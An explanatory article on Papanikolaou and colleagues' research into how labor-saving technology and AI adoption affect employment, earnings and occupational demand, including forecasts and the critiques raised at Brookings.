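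About half of the 2% average loss from labor-saving technology comes from a few people losing a lot. Higher exposure raised the chance of losing a job within five years by 1.1 percentage points, from a base of about 17%, and the earnings of people who lost their jobs fell by roughly 60%. Among the highest-paid 5%, labor-augmenting technology raised the chance of job loss by 3.8 points. The records don't show why anyone left. Kogan and colleagues counted a change of employer as a job loss if the worker's earnings growth was in the bottom fifth, so large losses are part of the definition.

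A related project studies the risk to workers from innovation by their own employer and by its competitors. The first version was *Technological Innovation and Labor Income Risk* (Kogan, Papanikolaou and colleagues, 2020), and the latest is *Winners and Losers* (Green, Kogan and colleagues, 2026). The 2013 draft of "Left Behind" had the same title as the latest version but is a different paper. In the 2026 paper's model, creative destruction exposes high earners to a concentrated risk of large losses and gives lower earners a better chance of moving up.

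It is harder to show that technology caused the losses found in the displacement study. Companies might invent labor-saving machines for jobs that were already in decline, or for workers whose pay was unusually high and about to fall anyway. Kogan and colleagues found that past wage growth did not predict exposure. They also predicted each industry's inventions from earlier breakthroughs in other fields of technology, which should have little to do with the industry's own labor market. Using these predictions, they estimated a 2.3% loss from labor-saving technology. The average loss from labor-augmenting technology was about the same as before but no longer statistically significant, while the 4.6% loss for the highest-paid workers held up. They knew when the patent office granted each patent, but not when companies started using the invention.

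All these losses are relative to other workers, some of whom gain. When an industry's average exposure rose by one standard deviation, everyone in the industry earned about 2.5% more over five years, apart from any effect of the technology on their own tasks. Kogan and colleagues attribute this to higher productivity, which lets the industry expand and hire. The 2.5% gain and the 2.1% loss from labor-saving technology refer to changes in exposure of different sizes, so subtracting one from the other does not show whether the average exposed worker came out ahead.

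## What has he found and said about AI and jobs?

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market* (2025), Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues studied how companies use AI by looking for it in employees' online résumés. Patents are a poor guide to companies' AI use because a bank that trains a standard algorithm on its own loan records has little to patent, and a patent does not show which companies use an invention. The figures below come from the paper's September 2025 revision.

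They used about 58 million LinkedIn profiles and 14 million job postings for publicly traded companies, collected by the data firm Revelio Labs. They searched the profiles for people who build or adapt AI for their employers, because these people have good reason to advertise their work. They then used a language model, Llama 3.1, to summarize what the AI in each job description was for. One JPMorgan employee, for example, used it to forecast risk and fraud in car, credit card and home loans. The search found more than a million uses of AI. This method misses AI that a company buys from outside, but the adoption rates by industry and company size had a correlation of 0.9 with those in a Census Bureau survey.

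Next they compared these uses with about 20,000 tasks in the US government's descriptions of occupations, again using embeddings. They counted a use as relevant to a task if the pair was among the closest 5%. A task's exposure at a company is the share of the company's AI uses that are relevant to it. People with the same job title can therefore have different exposure at different companies. JPMorgan's AI for fraud detection and financial forecasting is close to what accountants do, while Walmart's AI for pricing and supply chains is closer to what buyers and purchasing managers do.

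A close match between AI and a task could mean that AI replaces people in the task or helps them do it. To find out which, Hampole and colleagues looked at the skills companies asked for in job postings. When a task's exposure to AI was one standard deviation higher, the company's demand for the related skills fell by about 2% over the next five years, compared with other tasks in the same occupation at the same company. They therefore treat AI as a substitute for workers in the tasks it matches.

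### Mean exposure and concentration

A worker who loses one task to AI may still keep the job and do more of something else. Hampole and colleagues use two numbers to describe this:

mean exposure = sum of (task's weight × task's exposure)

concentration of exposure = sum of [task's weight × (task's exposure − mean exposure)²]

The weights add up to 1 and reflect how important each task is to the occupation.

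Suppose two jobs each have ten equally important tasks and a mean exposure of 0.2. In the first job, every task has an exposure of 0.2, so the concentration is 0. In the second, two tasks have an exposure of 1 and the other eight have an exposure of 0, so the concentration is 0.16 (0.2 × 0.8² + 0.8 × 0.2²). The worker in the second job can leave two tasks to AI and spend the time saved on the other eight. The worker in the first job has no safer task to move to, because AI can do a little of every task.

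In their economic model,

growth in a job's employment ≈ −(*a* × mean exposure) + (*b* × concentration) + effect of the company's growth + effect of the whole economy

where *b* is always positive. As in the displacement study, the sign of *a* depends on whether the work that AI takes over outweighs the extra demand for cheaper output. If it does, *a* is positive and mean exposure reduces employment. To estimate *a* and *b*, Hampole and colleagues multiplied both measures by the logarithm of one plus the company's number of AI uses, because a company with a thousand uses should affect its workers more than a company with one.

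### Where companies hire

Companies choose whether to use AI and what to use it for, so a simple comparison would mix up the effects of AI with the reasons for adopting it. Large, profitable companies adopt more AI, and they tend to grow slowly anyway. A company may also use AI for jobs it is struggling to fill.

Hampole and colleagues used companies' hiring ties to universities to isolate differences in the cost of adopting AI that were unrelated to the companies' prospects. Companies tend to keep hiring from the same universities, and some universities later produced far more AI specialists than others. For example, BNY Mellon and State Street are similar financial companies, but BNY Mellon hires mostly from universities in Pennsylvania, New York and New Jersey, while State Street hires mostly from those in New England. If the New England universities produce more AI specialists, State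 Street can adopt AI more cheaply than BNY Mellon.

The researchers predicted each company's AI staff by combining its hiring pattern from 2005–2009, before modern AI spread, with the share of each university's graduates who did AI work at other companies. To predict which tasks AI would affect, they used the AI that all other companies had adopted.

This works only if the old hiring pattern affects a company's later growth through AI alone, but a company that recruits at MIT may simply be a better company. Hampole and colleagues repeated the analysis without the 50 universities that produced the most AI workers, the 50 companies that employed the most, and the high-tech industries. The effects shrank slightly but remained statistically significant. The researchers did not directly measure whether companies in technology hubs also gain from their neighbors.

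In their preferred estimate, a one-standard-deviation rise in mean exposure reduced an occupation's share of its company's employment by about 14.5% over five years, while the same rise in concentration increased it by about 7.5%. Without the university method, the reduction was only 5.7% to 8.7% and the increase only 1.3% to 1.9%. Hampole and colleagues attribute the difference to measurement error. That is plausible, because many companies have only a few AI uses on record, but the estimated benefit from concentration still depends heavily on the method.

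### Why the net effect is small

Occupations with high mean exposure usually have concentrated exposure too, so the two effects partly cancel out. Companies that adopt AI also grow faster. A one-standard-deviation rise in adoption increased a company's revenue growth over five years by 9.7 percentage points and its employment growth by 6.8 points.

AI exposure peaked near the 90th percentile of pay. For the best-paid occupations, mean exposure alone would have reduced their share of employment by about 7% over five years, but after adding concentration and company growth, their share rose by about 3%. The net effect was close to zero for the middle 60% of the pay range. Within a given company, the employment share of well-paid jobs fell. At the 90th percentile of pay, the loss was 2.8% from mean exposure alone and 1.5% after allowing for concentration.

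Business and financial occupations lost 2.2% relative to the average, while legal occupations gained 7.6%. Food preparation and serving occupations lost 4.6% even though AI did few of their tasks, because restaurants and similar employers rarely adopted AI and grew more slowly. AI exposure explains about 14% of the differences in growth between occupations according to the paper's introduction, and 16% according to its conclusion.

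The data end in 2023 and ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so the study is mostly about older kinds of AI, such as fraud detection and sales forecasting. Legal occupations gained partly because these older kinds did little of their work, whereas generative AI can read and draft documents. Hampole and colleagues left computer and mathematical occupations, including programmers, out of the job estimates because many of these workers install and maintain the AI.

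### Two centuries of patents

In *Technology and Labor Markets* (2025), Liu, Papanikolaou and colleagues asked whether earlier technologies had affected jobs in the same way. They returned to patents, which go back far enough to cover those technologies, and used breakthrough patents to help separate cause from correlation. Official task descriptions begin only in 1939, so they had GPT-4o search the web and list the tasks of each census occupation in every decade from 1850 to 2010. The lists resembled the official descriptions for 1940, 1980 and 2010. There are no official descriptions to check the 19th-century lists against, and the economist William Kerr, who discussed the paper at Brookings, warned that a language model's account of the past may reflect today's information.

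The pattern resembled the one for AI. A one-standard-deviation rise in mean exposure reduced an occupation's employment growth by 11 to 13 percentage points over a decade, and the same rise in concentration raised it by about 6 or 7 points. The effects were close to zero between 1880 and 1920, when the census also changed how it defined occupations.

Throughout the 20th century, technology shifted demand toward occupations with more education, higher pay and more women. Most inventions took over manual tasks. Between 1910 and 1970, occupations grew faster when new technology matched their cognitive tasks, which suggests that the technology helped people do those tasks. Between 1960 and 2020, as computers spread, such occupations grew more slowly. Technology rarely matched interpersonal tasks, and when it did, it had no clear effect on employment.

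### A forecast for the next ten years

If AI replaces cognitive work as machines replaced manual work, the long shift in demand toward educated workers should partly reverse. Liu and colleagues forecast that demand for the most educated fifth of occupations will fall by 0.65% a year relative to the least educated fifth, or about 6% over ten years. They expect occupations in the middle of the education range to lose the most. They also forecast that demand for the occupations with the most women will fall by 0.53% a year relative to those with the fewest.

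The forecast assumes that AI can do every cognitive task that takes less than a year to learn. For these tasks, the price of "AI capital", meaning whatever a company uses to do a task with AI, falls by 14% a year, as the price of computers did from 1984 to 2015. The fall is half as large for tasks that take one to five years to learn, and tasks that take longer are unaffected. When Liu and colleagues used another group's ratings of which tasks generative AI can do, the gap between high- and low-education occupations nearly doubled, to 1.21% a year.

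The forecast also depends on how easily AI can replace a worker within a task. In the model,

effect of mean exposure on employment = −*ζ* × *s*(*ν* − *χ*) / [*ζ* + *sν* + (1 − *s*)*χ*]

where *ν* measures how easily AI replaces labor, *χ* how easily employers replace one occupation's work with another's, *ζ* how strongly workers respond to pay, and *s* is capital's share of costs. Liu and colleagues set *ν* at 4.63, *χ* at 1.34, *ζ* at 0.42 and *s* at 0.4. With these values, a 10% fall in the price of AI for all of an occupation's tasks reduces its employment by about 1.8%. The displacement study used 1.7 for *ν* in routine tasks, and with that value the loss would be only about 0.3%. Liu and colleagues chose 4.63 to fit their historical estimates, so the size of the forecast depends on AI resembling past technology in this respect.

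By late 2026, the assumption about what AI can do looked too cautious, at least for software. METR, an organization that tests AI systems, measures tasks by how long a skilled person would need to do them. The length of task that a model can complete half the time has risen fast. METR doesn't measure how long the work takes to learn, and most of its tasks involve software, but people usually need years of training to do such work.

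Prices have also fallen much faster than 14% a year on one measure, the cost of reaching a given benchmark score, which the research group Epoch AI has tracked. That cost differs from the price in the forecast. A company that wants AI to process insurance claims must also connect it to its own records and check the results, and those costs may fall slowly. A faster price fall would also raise the benefit from concentration proportionally more than the harm from mean exposure, because in the model's approximate formula the harm grows in proportion to the price fall and the benefit grows with its square.

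### Objections at Brookings

Christina Patterson, the paper's other discussant, objected that Liu and colleagues gave every task equal weight. The language model listed roughly ten to fifteen tasks for almost any occupation, even if it had to split one task into several. For a 1920s telephone operator, it listed plugging in cords, watching lights and ringing subscribers separately, although all are part of connecting calls. An automatic exchange would then seem to affect many tasks when it had eliminated the operator's core task. Patterson suggested that concentration may look helpful only because it picks out cases where technology spared an occupation's core task. If so, workers whose core task AI takes over can't count on moving to other tasks.

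Lawrence Schmidt, a coauthor, replied that splitting up an important task gives it more weight, because it appears several times in the list. Papanikolaou agreed that weights matter but said that the AI study had used official weights and found similar results. This only partly answers Patterson, because the official scores run from 1 to 5. Even if one task out of twelve scored 5 and the rest scored 1, that task would get only 31% of the weight. Patterson's estimate for the operator's core task, made with a language model, was roughly 80% of the job.

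Kerr's main doubt about the forecast was that it treats AI as purely cognitive. Companies are investing heavily in combining AI with robots and vehicles, and he said that once robotics is included, "all bets are off" about which occupations face the greatest threat. The published discussion includes no reply to this objection. It matters a great deal because the forecast assumes AI won't affect manual tasks, which is why manual occupations gain ground in it.

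Michèle Tertilt was surprised by the prediction that AI would reduce demand for women's work, since many women are teachers, nurses or childcare workers, whose jobs seem hard to automate. She suspected that the equal weights exaggerated the importance of the few hours these workers spend on tasks AI could do. Papanikolaou replied that the prediction comes from the large number of women in clerical and administrative jobs, where he and his coauthors expect AI to be able to do most of the tasks. His reply explains why the predicted effect is negative, but the prediction could still overstate the losses in nursing or teaching.

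### Older workers or younger ones

Historically, technology hurt older workers most. Liu and colleagues followed age groups in the census over ten years. When an occupation's mean exposure was one standard deviation higher, employment growth was 11.4 percentage points lower among people who started the decade aged 46–65 and 6.7 points lower among those aged 26–45. Among those aged 16–25, the difference was 2.4 points and not statistically significant. Most of young workers' advantage disappeared once the researchers accounted for concentration, which helped the youngest group about twice as much as the others. Younger workers were apparently better at moving to tasks that technology had not affected.

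Early evidence on generative AI points the other way. Using records from the payroll company ADP, Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues found employment losses among workers aged 22–25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, while exposure made little difference to older workers. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market is still in the first inning* cites studies that conflict with this. One found that unemployment rose less in highly exposed occupations. Another found that job postings fell more in those occupations, but that the fall began in 2022, which is early for an effect of generative AI.

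The share of young workers can also fall without young workers losing jobs. Chandar and Klein Teeselink (2026), in *How Does AI Change Labor Demand?*, used data from 41 countries to study foreign branches of companies that adopted generative AI. Junior employees became a smaller share of the branches' workforce, mainly because the number of senior employees grew.

Liu and colleagues expected younger workers to suffer less from AI because they can learn new skills more easily. But in their forecast they also assumed that AI will take over tasks that need little experience, which are often the tasks companies give to beginners.

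### His public statements

In a Brookings podcast about the paper, *What jobs will be most affected by AI?* (2025), Papanikolaou was less worried about young workers than the interviewer, Molly Kinder, was. He argued that companies use entry-level jobs to train and select future managers, so a company that stopped hiring beginners would eventually have no one to promote. He added that education might change instead, with people combining part-time work and study. Schmidt was more open to the idea that generative AI is different. He compared it to an intern who works in a fraction of a second, and thought that knowing whether its answers are right could become very valuable.

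In November 2025, Papanikolaou said he used ChatGPT to copy-edit his papers, which left him more time for research. For anything more complicated, he said there was a 50/50 chance that its answer would be superficially convincing but wrong.

He has repeatedly pointed out the limits of what the research can show. The results compare occupations with one another and show little about total employment. When other economists at the Brookings meeting suggested adding assumptions about labor supply to forecast the total, he said this was possible but the assumptions would be hard to pin down. On the podcast he also said, "our paper is not really about what happens to individual workers." Demand for an occupation can rise while the workers already in it gain nothing, as the displacement study found. He called the AI forecast the most speculative part of the paper and described it as a series of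 "what ifs".

Bryan Seegmiller, another coauthor, made the claim that AI is "turning back the clock" in Kellogg Insight's *Is AI Turning Back the Clock on the Job Market?* (2026). He also advised workers to develop skills that AI cannot yet replace. Papanikolaou's advice to policymakers was that workers need a way to learn new skills when technology makes their old ones obsolete. He did not discuss AI safety or regulation in the podcast or at the Brookings meeting.

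He has also commented on how AI could affect shareholders. In *AI and Stock Prices*, the Kent Clark Center asked a panel of finance economists whether an AI productivity boom would substantially reduce the stock market value of companies with many white-collar employees. The panel was unconvinced, and many members were uncertain, according to the Center's *A New Kind of AI Worry*. Papanikolaou wrote that companies gain value if they adopt AI and keep the savings, or if it helps them grow faster. But they could lose value if new competitors adopt it sooner and displace them, a risk he had modeled in "Left Behind".
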